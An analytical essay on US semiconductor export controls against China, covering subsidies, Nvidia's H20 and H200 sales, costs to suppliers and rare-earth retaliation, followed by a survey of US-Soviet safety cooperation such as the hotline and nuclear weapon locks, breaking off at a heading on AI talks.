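Beijing had been funding a domestic chip industry for eight years when the US imposed its October 2022 chip controls. China's National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund, raised $22 billion in 2014 and $29 billion in 2019, according to Defence24's *Why have US chip export controls failed?*. A third round in 2024 raised $47.5 billion. The same article cites an estimate of $142 billion in total state support for chips between 2014 and 2023. The controls were in place for only the last fifteen months of that period.

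The second round was about 32 per cent larger than the first. If the third had grown at the same rate, it would have raised about 38 billion dollars, so by this rough estimate the controls added at most 9 or 10 billion. The second round, in 2019, may itself have been partly a response to American pressure, since it followed the ZTE cut-off. The size of the third round is also a poor measure of money spent, because officials have paid it out slowly after corruption scandals in the earlier rounds. A separate state venture fund, launched in late 2025, aims to mobilise up to 1 trillion yuan (about 144 billion dollars) over fifteen to twenty years, but it covers artificial intelligence and other technologies as well as chips.

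Defence24 argues that the controls backfired and treats the growth of these funds as proof. The dates make that doubtful, but they don't support the opposite view either. In 2015 Beijing set a target of meeting 70 per cent of its chip demand from domestic production by 2025, but it reached only about 30 per cent. In equipment, seven years of subsidies had left local firms with no more than 15 per cent of the market. The subsidies built up the toolmakers but won them few customers. If subsidies produced the machines and the controls brought buyers for them, neither would have created the present industry alone, and there is no single correct way to divide the credit.

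### Foreign machines and Beijing's own restrictions

Some of China's apparent substitution still depends on foreign equipment. SMIC makes its most advanced chips on ASML machines that it bought while it could. Huawei's plants use ASML machines shipped in 2023 and 2024, some of them probably through intermediaries. China therefore raised its output after 2022 partly by using up a stock of foreign goods. That growth is weak evidence that Chinese firms can replace the machines when they wear out. ASML now needs Dutch licences even to support many of the machines it has already sold.

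Chinese policy also explains some of the shift away from Nvidia. Chinese companies need their government's approval to import even the Nvidia chips that Washington allows. In 2024 the industry ministry reportedly told telecommunications operators to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027. So when Nvidia's share fell in 2026, both governments were restricting its sales in China. A critic of the controls can reply that Beijing turned away good chips only because Washington had shown that it might stop supplying them. That is plausible for Nvidia's chips but less convincing for older, simpler chips, which the controls mostly left alone. CSIS reports that Chinese capacity to make these older chips grew four times as fast as world demand between 2014 and 2025.

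### What the analysts conclude

CSIS concludes that the controls "clearly accelerated" China's drive for self-reliance and that this was their main effect. It accepts that they slowed the deployment of large AI models and kept Chinese factories from getting past 7 nanometres, but expects the advantage to be temporary. Its evidence is figures from before and after 2022, and it acknowledges that no comprehensive data exist on how fast Chinese buyers have turned to local chips. It also links the controls to a 9.8 per cent fall in China's chip output in 2022, although they began in October and cannot have caused most of a full year's decline. A later CSIS assessment, Wessner's *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (2026), is more favourable to the controls. It argues that they can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership, and recommends narrow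 restrictions combined with sustained investment in American innovation.

Triolo goes further than either and writes that the strategy of using chokepoints has failed, but his own findings support a narrower claim. By his account, China still cannot make AI chips with good yields or current-generation memory in volume, and probably won't have a production-ready extreme ultraviolet machine this decade. If the strategy was meant to stop China from building a chip industry, it has failed, but these are large delays. His argument that only relaxing the controls would now hold back Chinese toolmakers is stronger. Relaxing them would do so by giving Chinese factories better foreign machines, and so more chips, which is what Washington is trying to prevent.

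### Company gains and share listings

In *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* (September 2026), Hale relayed a report that Chinese companies had benefited from the American restrictions. But companies can benefit without removing a chokepoint, since a firm that wins customers from an absent foreign rival may still make a worse product.

Share sales by Chinese chip companies are no better as proof. A count of new listings would mean little without a similar count for industries the controls don't cover, and Chinese regulators influence which companies may list. Deloitte's *Mainland and HK IPO markets 2025 review 2026 outlook* reports that listing reviews emphasise how well a company fits national strategy, and KPMG's *HK delivers strongest first half IPO performance in 5 years* (2026) reports plans to admit AI firms through one of the listing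 routes on Shanghai's Star Market, a stock exchange board for technology companies. If regulators favour chip companies, more of them will list, whether or not they have solved any technical problem.

A stock market listing also proves little, because it raises money for something a company has yet to achieve. Moore Threads and MetaX, two designers of AI chips, went public in late 2025 while still competing for a limited share of SMIC's advanced production lines, and the money they raised did not directly expand that capacity. A better test would be when a Chinese factory first used a local version of a particular product in volume, and how many working chips it made with it.

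### Huawei's target for 2028

Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, reportedly told Xi Jinping at a meeting in February 2025 that China's chip industry could be about 70 per cent self-sufficient by 2028. Triolo traced the figure to an unofficial summary that circulated online after the meeting. The official People's Daily quoted Ren only as saying that worries about chips and operating systems had eased. The summary also doesn't make clear what the 70 per cent refers to. If it means spending on factory equipment, and lithography takes a quarter of that spending and stays entirely foreign, Chinese firms would need to supply about 93 per cent of everything else.

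Triolo thinks the target is attainable in some areas but not in all. Others question whether Huawei has what it would need to reach it. The technology analyst Rui Ma noted that a system Huawei announced in September, built around 4,096 Ascend 960 chips, looked smaller than the one it had outlined before, and she asked what this meant for its plans to scale up, according to dpa-AFX's *Huawei Moves Up Ascend 960DT AI Chip Launch To Q1 2027* (2026). Sceptics in the chip industry say that nobody has publicly demonstrated a stable source of extreme ultraviolet light in China, let alone a complete machine. Huawei has acknowledged that its production capacity is limited. The believers' best reply is that Beijing would hide a breakthrough if it had one, but the same argument would support almost any claim about the project. The missed target for 2025 is another reason for caution.

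### How large is the acceleration?

Equipment is the only part of the industry for which figures from before and after the controls allow even a rough estimate. If local firms went from nothing to 15 per cent of the market in the seven years to 2021, they gained about 2 percentage points a year. At that pace they would have had about 23 per cent in 2025 instead of 35, and would have reached 35 in about 2031. On that assumption, everything that changed after 2021, including the controls, brought the industry forward by about six years. The effect of the controls alone could easily be half that, because subsidised toolmakers might have improved faster anyway once their products became usable. It could also be larger, because local firms did not really start from nothing, so their earlier pace was slower.

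The gain is also mostly in machines for older chips, while the chips that matter most for AI need every part of the supply chain to work. There is no visible acceleration in finished lithography machines, although research on extreme ultraviolet light has clearly increased. It is too early to tell for memory, because the foreign supply stopped only two years ago.

By the middle of 2026, faster growth in China's chip industry had not yet made up for the lost imports. IDC's figures imply that total shipments of AI chips in China were only about 5 per cent higher than a year earlier, because the additional Chinese chips mostly replaced Nvidia's. Over roughly the same period, ByteDance and Alibaba were asking to put more than a million H200s in data centres abroad. Chinese chipmakers would have to meet that unmet demand too before anyone could say that the controls had left China with more compute.

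## What does a state gain by selling to its rival, and what does refusal cost?

Chinese companies would buy far more American chips than the export controls allow, so the controls reduce American suppliers' revenue every year. They have also led to job losses, although the leading chip companies have kept raising their research budgets, and they have encouraged China to restrict exports of minerals that American industry cannot easily replace. Supporters of trade argue that selling would keep China dependent on American technology. Washington tried this in December 2025, when it agreed to let Nvidia sell China a powerful chip, but Beijing kept most of the chips out.

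### The case for selling

A chip company pays for a chip's design once, however many it sells, so every extra customer helps pay for the next design. China bought about 24 per cent of the world's chips in 2024, and a company shut out of a market that size has less to spend on staying ahead.

Sales also affect which technology the rival's engineers learn. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, argued that to keep its advantage, the United States needs its chips to be widely used, especially in China, which has perhaps half the world's AI developers (Tom's Hardware, *China suspends rare-earth export control measures*, 2025). Developers who write for Nvidia's CUDA software produce tools that make Nvidia's chips more useful to everyone. If they have to write for Huawei's chips, they improve Huawei's software instead, and customers in other countries may eventually find it good enough.

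If a foreign supplier keeps selling, the rival's own producers don't get the captive market that denial would give them. With Nvidia selling in China, Huawei would have less income and fewer customers to learn from, and the Chinese government would have to pay more to keep the company going.

Trade also gives the supplier dependence leverage, the power to hurt a buyer by stopping supply. A government loses this leverage once it has banned all sales. If it keeps selling, it can save the threat of a cutoff for a crisis, such as a war over Taiwan, and a rival whose companies depend on its chips has one more reason to avoid that crisis.

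A state can earn money, crowd out the rival's producers and keep its lead by selling chips that are better than the rival's but a generation or two behind its own best. This strategy adds a commercial purpose to the old sliding scale.

### What refusal costs the seller's companies

American suppliers lose money when the government bans sales to their customers. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, a 2024 Federal Reserve Bank of New York study by Crosignani, Han and colleagues, compared American companies whose Chinese customers had been put on an export control list with similar American companies. After a customer's listing, a supplier's share price fell by 2.5 per cent more than market movements would predict. The average supplier lost 857 million dollars in market value, and the total loss was 130 billion, which implies about 150 suppliers. Their revenue, profits, employment and bank borrowing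 also fell.

Suppliers lost more because they also dropped Chinese customers that were not on any list, apparently fearing that those customers would pass the goods on. Over the next three years, Crosignani and colleagues found no sign that the suppliers had replaced them with customers at home or in other countries. The listed Chinese companies found new Chinese suppliers, and foreign companies that already sold to them earned more. The 130 billion dollars measures investors' guesses about all future profits, so it is much larger than the sales lost in any one year.

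Foreign makers of chipmaking equipment sold more after the American controls. Bonnet and colleagues followed 32 categories of chips, materials and machines from January 2017 to August 2024 and compared the restricted ones with trade that the controls did not affect. American chip exports to China fell by 21 per cent. Chipmaking equipment exports from the other countries in the study rose by 66 per cent, or about 11.45 billion dollars a year. The European Union's equipment exports rose by 139 per cent and Japan's by 65 per cent.

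American toolmakers' own exports did not change significantly, so the 11.45 billion should not be counted as business they lost. Chinese factories were probably buying early, since the Dutch and Japanese governments were preparing controls of their own, and Beijing was paying for new plants anyway. The extra machines still hurt the United States, because they added to the Chinese industry it was trying to hold back.

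*Decoupling Risks* (Long 2025), published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, gives a much larger estimate, for a complete break in chip sales. China bought 151 billion dollars of chips in 2024, of which American companies supplied 50.7 per cent. Losing all of those sales would cost the companies about 77 billion dollars in the first year. They spend 17.7 per cent of their revenue on research, so their research spending would fall by about 14 billion dollars, or 24 per cent. The industry would also support about 80,000 fewer jobs.

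Long calculates these figures by simple multiplication, assuming that no company finds another buyer and that research spending falls in proportion to revenue. The United States has not banned the sale of most kinds of chip to China, so Long's mildest case, in which only listed Chinese companies lose access, is closer to actual policy. In that case, the loss is about 8 billion dollars in sales and 1 billion in research spending.

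The model also estimates that South Korean, European, Taiwanese and Japanese companies would take about 62 billion of the 77 billion dollars in lost sales, and Chinese companies only 9 billion. If that is right, denial by one country mostly moves business to its allies, a common cause of disputes among them. But Long divides the lost sales according to each country's present share of the world market, and Beijing would surely steer more of the orders than that to Chinese firms. Long also assumes that American companies supply 50.7 per cent of every type of chip China buys, although they make only 25 per cent of the world's memory chips. This exaggerates South Korea's gain, most of which is in memory.

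CSIS looked for damage to research and found none. Besides the 2022 controls, it studied the listing of Huawei in 2019. In the two years after the listing, affected and unaffected companies both raised research spending by about 30 per cent, while patent filings rose by 21 per cent at the affected companies and 12 per cent at the others. CSIS also read what the companies told investors and found no manager who said that the controls had reduced innovation. But its sample makes a good result more likely, because it included only the 30 companies in a leading chip index in September 2024 and so left out any that the controls had hurt badly enough to drop out.

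These findings are compatible because Crosignani and colleagues studied suppliers of all kinds, many of which had no boom to make up for a lost customer, while CSIS studied the winners of one booming industry. Even Crosignani and colleagues found no significant fall in capital spending, which suggests that suppliers did not expect their long-term prospects to change much.

Nvidia's accounts show how much the boom hid the loss. The first three columns below come from Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot?* (2025), and the last is derived from them.

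| Year | Revenue from China, including Hong Kong | Share of Nvidia's revenue | Revenue from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $7.1 billion | 26% | $20 billion |
| 2022 | $5.8 billion | 21.5% | $21 billion |
| 2023 | $10.3 billion | 17% | $50 billion |
| 2024 | $17.1 billion | 13% | $114 billion |
| 2025 (nine months) | $11.3 billion | 7.6% | $137 billion |

China's share of Nvidia's sales halved between 2021 and 2024, although Nvidia's sales there more than doubled. If they had grown as fast as its sales elsewhere, they would have reached about 40 billion dollars in 2024. On that assumption, and if Nvidia could have made the extra chips, export controls cost it about 23 billion dollars in sales that year.

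The same doubt applies to forecasts for the remote-access rule of November 2026. The investment bank Jefferies expected the rule to cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by 44 to 62 billion dollars in the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said it would not reduce the company's revenue, because other customers were already waiting for the chips.

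### The H20 and H200 in China

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after US export rules of October 2023 barred the models it had been selling there. The Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025, then agreed in July to let them resume. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised the US government 15 per cent of the revenue from the company's AI chips in China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*.

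That July the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said on television that the United States wanted to sell China enough chips to get its developers addicted to American technology. Chinese regulators soon summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 had security flaws. By the end of the year Beijing had barred Chinese technology companies and government-funded data centres from buying Nvidia's AI chips, according to Business Day's *Alibaba and ByteDance move to secure Nvidia's H200 chips* (2025). In the quarter that ended in October 2025, Nvidia sold about 50 million dollars of H20s, out of total revenue of 57 billion. A seller that says it wants to make a rival dependent gives the rival's government a good reason to refuse to buy.

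In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200, which is almost six times as powerful as the H20. Officials in Washington had come to think that selling it, while withholding newer ones, might slow China's efforts to replace American chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. Chinese officials held emergency meetings, and one proposal would have made companies buy Chinese chips in a set ratio to H200s, as Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025) reports.

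David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had backed selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China as a way to take customers from Huawei, but within days he doubted that it would work. "They're rejecting our chips," he said (quoted in Eastland, 2025, *China rejecting Nvidia's H200 chips, pushing for self-reliance*). He thought the Chinese government had worked out the American plan and wanted to protect Huawei.

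The American licensing terms of January 2026 were also strict. Nvidia could ship China no more than half the quantity it sold to American customers for domestic use, and the chips had to pass through the United States, where they were independently tested and the government collected a 25 per cent tariff (Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*). Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but Beijing let few of the chips in. By November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, while several large internet companies had each received about 10,000.

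On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the H200 and related chips to China. It gave no reason, but Huang had resigned the week before, and the company's sales to China were under heavy scrutiny. Sales of these licensed chips had brought in 2.4 billion dollars in the previous quarter, about 2 per cent of Nvidia's revenue.

Beijing refused the H200s despite strong demand for them. By the end of October unofficial dealers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (900,000 dollars) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that American rules allow, worth more than 35 billion dollars at list price. Chinese companies would therefore probably have bought many H200s if their government had let them, and Huawei would probably have lost orders.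 Beijing's refusal is some evidence that it shared Sacks's view of what the chips would do.

But Beijing also chose which chips to let in. In July, officials reportedly told companies they could buy limited quantities of H200s to train models, probably fewer than 200,000 in total, and should prefer Chinese chips to run finished models. China could use American chips where it had no good substitute and keep the rest of the market for its own producers. American sellers earn some income this way, but gain little leverage and take few customers from Huawei.

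The effect on software is harder to judge. Most leading Chinese developers have kept using CUDA despite few legal sales of top chips, partly because they could use smuggled and rented ones. The reported moves by DeepSeek and Alibaba to Chinese hardware may be the start of the shift Huang warned of, but Beijing's pressure to buy Chinese chips would have pushed them that way anyway.

### Why supporters of tight controls are unconvinced

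Supporters of tight controls think the income argument fails while chips are scarce. If Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, a chip sold to Alibaba is one that an American company goes without, and refusing Alibaba costs Nvidia nothing. Kress's remark about waiting customers supports this view. A maker of ordinary chips or factory machines may have no other customer waiting, and in that case Long's arithmetic is more accurate.

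They make a similar objection to the claim that sales would weaken Huawei. Huawei cannot make enough AI chips to meet demand. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese companies want 3 million chips a year and Huawei can make 1 million. If Nvidia sells them another million, Huawei still sells everything it makes, and China has 2 million chips instead of 1 million. Competition could lower Huawei's prices and so its profits, but Huawei would not make fewer chips until the shortage ended. Supporters of trade can answer that the shortage will end, and that by then customers who have spent years adapting to Huawei's chips will be hard to win back.

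Opponents of such sales also dispute that older chips are safe to sell, since leading developers may still be using them. According to Asianet Newsable, the Institute for Progress found that in December 2025, 18 of the world's 20 most powerful publicly documented AI chip clusters, including the top seven, ran mainly on chips from the H200's generation, which is one behind the newest.

Selling to a rival gives a state leverage only if it is prepared to stop. When companies earn a lot from a rival, they lobby against any cut-off, so trade can make the seller less willing to stop as well as making the buyer more dependent. Nvidia has 2 per cent of its revenue at stake and could stop shipping the H200 to China without much difficulty. Applied Materials and Lam Research, two American makers of chipmaking equipment, each made more than a third of their sales in China in 2024 and would find it much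 harder to stop.

### Russian gas and the two sides of dependence

A supplier's leverage over a buyer depends on what each would lose if sales stopped. Suppose, with invented figures, that a cut-off would cost the buyer 20 billion dollars and the supplier 4 billion in sales. The supplier demands a concession that would cost the buyer 10 billion. The buyer does better to give in, as long as it believes the supplier will accept the loss. If the buyer has already paid for stockpiles and a second supplier, so that a cut-off would cost it only 8 billion, it does better to refuse. The supplier must then back down or lose 4 billion without winning the concession.

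Dependence on the gas trade limited both Europe and Russia. In 2021 the European Union bought about 45 per cent of its imported gas from Russia, and Germany bought more than half. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the EU banned Russian coal and most Russian oil but not gas, because several members could not run their factories or heat their homes without it. Russia then cut supplies itself, stopping deliveries to Poland and Bulgaria in April, when they refused to pay in roubles, and shutting the main pipeline to Germany by early September. At their peak, European gas prices were more than ten times their usual level, and governments spent hundreds of billions of euros protecting households and companies.

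At first Russia earned more from gas, because the rise in prices outweighed the fall in volume. Europe's dependence limited its choices for a year or so, but it did not abandon Ukraine. It bought liquefied gas by ship and used less, and by 2023 Russia supplied only about 15 per cent of its imported gas. The harm to Russia has lasted longer, because its state gas company, Gazprom, could not send the lost volume elsewhere. The pipelines from its western Siberian fields led to Europe, and in 2023 Gazprom reported its first annual loss in more than twenty years.

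Selling chips gives a seller less leverage than selling gas, but it also leaves the seller less dependent on the buyer. If China refuses a chip, Nvidia can ship it to a customer in Texas, so Nvidia is much less tied to its buyer than Gazprom was. But a chip works for years after delivery, so cutting off chips only keeps the buyer from adding more and replacing old ones, whereas cutting off gas can stop a factory within days. Rented chips are more like gas, because the data centre's operator can end a customer's access at once. Renting therefore gives the United States more leverage than selling, provided that a government willing to cut off access controls the data centres.

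### Rare earths and the truce

China has its own leverage as a seller of minerals, and has used it more often as American controls have spread. In August 2023 it began to require licences for exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips and optics. China produced 99 per cent of the world's gallium in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S*. In December 2024 it banned sales of both metals, and of antimony, to the United States. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that observers widely took the ban as retaliation for the chip controls the Biden administration had just expanded.

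China next restricted rare earths, requiring export licences for seven of them in April 2025, after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world. Licences were slow to arrive, and other countries ran short. On 9 October, ten days after BIS had widened the reach of the Entity List, China extended its controls to foreign companies. They would need a Chinese licence to re-export products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of the value. China would refuse exports to foreign armed forces and decide case by case on exports for chip and AI work with military potential (The Nation Thailand's *China escalates rare earth controls to include mining technologies* (2025)). American controls already applied to foreign goods in a similar way.

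Trump threatened a 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods and a ban on exports of critical software. Within weeks he and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed to a truce. China suspended the October controls for a year. The United States delayed the Affiliates Rule, which extends the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed firms, according to Clark Hill's *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls* (2025).

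China's threat to cut off rare earths led the United States to put off a new rule, but not to end the chip controls or lift its ban on Nvidia's best chips. Trump approved the H200 about six weeks after Busan, but Beijing then kept most of those chips out, so they were probably not the concession it most wanted. It is hard to say how much of China's retaliation to attribute to denial. China's December 2024 ban followed chip controls, its April 2025 licences followed tariffs, and its October expansion followed an export control in the middle of a tariff dispute.

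Both sides have since extended the truce for short periods. The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* reports that on 9 November 2026 China extended its pause on the rare earth controls until 10 January 2027. On 24 November it suspended the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 January. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told VOA that China still requires licences and still forbids sales to American military users. A two-month extension lets China keep threatening to reimpose the controls while the two governments negotiate.

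The American remote-access rule came between those two extensions. On 17 November China's Commerce Ministry promised countermeasures if the United States insisted on the rule (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). A week later the ministry nevertheless extended the suspension on minerals. On 1 December it complained about the rule again, along with sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups and more than 20 measures by the American telecommunications regulator since Busan (Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*).

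Supporters of tight controls argue that giving way to a threat over minerals invites the next one, and that the remedy is to find other suppliers. China's 2010 cuts to rare earth exports partly support this view, since manufacturers abroad learned to use less. Every month of truce also gives American companies time to stockpile, which weakens the threat. But new refineries take years to build, and China keeps much of its leverage until they open.

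### China's limits on its own AI exports

China has also begun to restrict exports of its AI technology. On 16 October 2026 two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI, to a list of those that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. The draft would ban exports of some AI tools for writing malicious code and of models that companies train on China's most sensitive data. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), exporters would need a licence for certain chip designs, methods of linking more than 10,000 AI chips, and the weights and source code of the most advanced models. The public comment period has ended, but the ministries have not published a final list. Exporters must already register transfers of any technology in the draft.

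A model counts as advanced if its training took at least 10²⁶ calculations, it has at least 2 trillion parameters (also called weights), or it ranks in the world's top ten on certain measures. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), no released Chinese model has met the training test, and the largest took about a fifth of that amount. Four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, exceed 2 trillion parameters. The ranking test is so broad that officials could apply it to many others.

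ChinaTalk describes the list as a set of dependencies that Beijing can use against other countries, as it has used rare earths. The Commerce Ministry says it wants to prevent misuse, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. The list could serve both purposes. A ban on exporting tools that write malicious code makes sense on safety grounds alone, but licences for chip designs and the most capable models look more like protection for an industry that has become valuable. The list also includes solar panel technology, and China already dominates that market.

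The draft is a much weaker means of pressure than the rare earth controls. It exempts technology that is already public, offers automatic licences for releasing models openly, and lets foreigners use Chinese models over the internet. American companies have good models of their own. People who have already downloaded Kimi K3 can keep using it whatever Beijing decides, so China could withhold only later models from them. The draft may still make Chinese developers more cautious. Alibaba recently released the newest version of its main Qwen model without its weights, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.

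## How have rivals cooperated on safety while competing?

A state that sells chips or minerals to a rival has to weigh its income against the rival's gain in capability. Safety cooperation, meaning joint or shared measures that lower the risk of accidents, loss of control or misread intentions, poses a smaller dilemma because it doesn't aim to make the two sides equally capable. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on several such measures while the Western embargo was in force. The United States and China have agreed to discuss the risks of AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but there is no clear public record of a formal meeting in their AI dialogue.

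### A direct line between Washington and Moscow

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the American government took almost twelve hours to receive and decode a long message in which the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered terms for a settlement. A second, tougher message arrived before Washington had answered the first. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link, which opened that August. The "hotline" was a pair of teleprinters, because writing gave leaders more time to think than talking on the telephone. Each side wrote in its own language and translated the messages it received.

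The two countries' engineers had to encrypt the messages without showing each other how they protected their own military secrets. They used a publicly known method in which the sender and receiver hold identical paper tapes of random characters. A machine combines each character of the message with the next one on the tape, and nobody uses that piece of tape again. The machines were commercial products from Norway. Each country made the tapes for its own messages and delivered copies through its embassy, so neither learned anything about the other's codes.

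American and Soviet leaders first used the hotline between their capitals in a crisis in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the Liberty, the United States sent carrier aircraft towards it. President Johnson told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the planes were only going to investigate. The hotline existed to prevent mistakes such as Soviet commanders taking the flight for an American attack, though nobody can show that they would have done so without the message.

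Rivals can still send each other false messages over a fast channel. When President Carter used the Washington–Moscow hotline in 1979 to protest the invasion of Afghanistan, Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for Soviet troops, even though those troops had just killed its leader.

### Rules for warships

American and Soviet warships often followed each other closely in the 1960s, and some captains tried to force the other ship to turn away. In May 1967 the American destroyer Walker collided with two Soviet destroyers in two days in the Sea of Japan. Five years later the two countries signed an agreement on preventing incidents at sea. It required captains to keep clear of the other navy's formations, use agreed signals when manoeuvring nearby, and stop simulating attacks by aiming guns or missiles at the other side's ships.

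The agreement did not limit how many ships either navy had, where they sailed or what weapons they carried, and it left out submerged submarines. Soviet negotiators wanted a fixed minimum distance between ships, but the Americans refused. A fixed distance would have made it harder for each navy to watch the other.

Under the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, American and Soviet naval officers met privately every year to go through complaints. American officials reported fewer serious incidents after 1972, and the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones called the agreement a quiet success for arms control in a 1985 article. It is uncertain how much of this decline the agreement caused, because relations were already improving when the two countries signed it. The agreement also could not settle disputes about where ships had the right to sail. In February 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped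 two American warships passing through waters off Crimea that Moscow claimed.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the agreement in Moscow just over two weeks after American aircraft mined the harbour of Haiphong in North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. Soviet cargo ships were using the port at the time. The Soviet Union protested but went ahead with the summit because it wanted the arms control treaties that the two leaders were to sign there.

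### Locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from arming until someone enters a code. The United States developed these locks around 1960, when it had weapons in allied countries and worried that someone might seize or fire one without the president's permission. A Soviet officer who fired a weapon without permission would have been just as dangerous to Americans, so the United States had reason to want locks on Soviet weapons too.

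In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Defense Department's senior lawyer, described the locks on American nuclear weapons in a public speech at an arms control conference in Michigan. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) cite this in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* as a case of a leading country choosing to share a technology because doing so served its interests. They add that the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about weapons. The Americans could withhold the codes and the details of how a lock fitted into a particular warhead.

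The Soviet Union later put comparable locks on its own weapons. It is hard to say how much the Americans contributed, since Soviet leaders already kept tight control over their warheads and might have thought of locks anyway. Helping also carried a risk, because a government that trusts its locks may be more willing to send weapons to units in the field, where more people could misuse them. The Americans judged the risk of an unauthorised launch to be worse.

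### Securing Soviet weapons after 1991

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, it left long-range nuclear weapons in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. Guards were going unpaid, and many stores of uranium and plutonium had poor fences and no reliable inventory. US senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar persuaded Congress to let the Defense Department spend up to 400 million dollars on the problem, and the programme continued for two decades.

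After the Soviet Union broke up, the United States paid for secure containers, safer railway wagons, fences and alarms, and for cutting up missiles and submarines. By the end of 1996, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had sent their warheads to Russia. In 1994 an American team, with the Kazakh government's agreement, flew about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium out of Kazakhstan. Neither Russia nor the United States had to reveal how its warheads worked. Russia also kept Americans out of many of its most sensitive sites, and the United States had trouble confirming what Russia put in a large storage building that American money had helped to pay for.

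There is no confirmed case of anyone stealing a complete Soviet warhead. Preventing such thefts was a goal of the US-funded Nunn-Lugar programme, though Russia might have protected its warheads without help. Arms control treaties already required Russia to dismantle many of the missiles that the programme helped destroy, so their destruction was not entirely due to the programme either. Its effect is clearest where Russian or Kazakh officials had no money to do the work themselves.

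This is also the weakest example of cooperation between active competitors, because in the 1990s Russia was poor and relations were friendly. American officials worried more about Russia losing control of its nuclear materials than about hostile acts by Russia. When the rivalry returned, most of the cooperation ended. Russia let the main agreement lapse in 2013 and turned down most further American help with securing its nuclear materials from 2015.

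### Why the United States shared with Moscow but not with Beijing

Rivals could cooperate on the hotline, the rules for warships and the fences without discussing the inside of a weapon. Locks are harder because they are part of the weapon. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024) asks why the United States shared nuclear safety and security technology with some rivals and not others. It shared the technology with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s and with Russia in the 1990s. It held back from China in the 1990s and from Pakistan in the 2000s, although it had reason to fear an accident or a theft there too.

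Ding argues that how rivals can share a safety technology depends on how complicated it is. An early weapon lock worked roughly like a combination lock on an electrical switch, keeping the arming circuit disconnected until someone entered the right code. A competent engineer could design a version from that description, so a public speech was enough to share the technology.

Later American locks are built into the warhead with other safety devices, so that a thief can't simply rewire the weapon. An American engineer would have to describe how the warhead is built and how someone might try to set it off in order to explain where such a lock should go and why nobody can get around it. The recipient would also have to describe its own weapon to get useful advice. Some of the skill is tacit, so the two countries' engineers would have to work side by side. A government will allow this contact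 only if it trusts the people involved not to reveal too much.

This is why earlier contact between specialists matters in Ding's account. American and Soviet weapons scientists had worked together in the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, when each country measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. Some of the same people arranged the exchanges between weapons laboratories after the Soviet Union collapsed. They already knew one another and had practice in sharing measurements without revealing weapon designs.

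American and Chinese scientists had less of this history. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, writes that nuclear cooperation began soon after the political opening of the early 1970s. China was a latecomer in nuclear science, nuclear power and civil nuclear safety, while the United States led in all three. When one side holds most of the knowledge, an exchange can easily look like a gift or like spying. In 1999 a committee of Congress accused China of stealing American warhead designs, and contacts between the two countries' weapons laboratories stopped.

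In Pakistan's case, the recipient distrusted the supplier. After 2001 the United States gave Pakistan equipment and training to guard its nuclear sites, but it did not supply locks for the weapons. American officials worried that supplying them might be illegal and reveal too much. Pakistani officers worried that an American lock might contain a hidden switch that would let Washington disable their weapons.

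Four cases can't rule out other explanations. The Soviet Union had far more weapons than China or Pakistan, so an accident there was more likely to hurt Americans, and the United States may have tried harder to help it. Russia in the 1990s was also easier to help than China, since few Americans then thought of it as a serious rival. Still, good relations don't easily explain the early locks, because McNaughton gave his speech two months after the Cuban missile crisis.

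Existing cooperation between rivals can also weaken. China and the United States opened a joint training centre for nuclear security outside Beijing in 2016. Strategic competition has since "derailed official engagement" on nuclear security, according to NTI (2026), an American non-profit organisation that works on nuclear risks. In July 2026 NTI helped bring experts from both countries to the centre for unofficial talks.

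### Talks on AI, from Geneva to Washington

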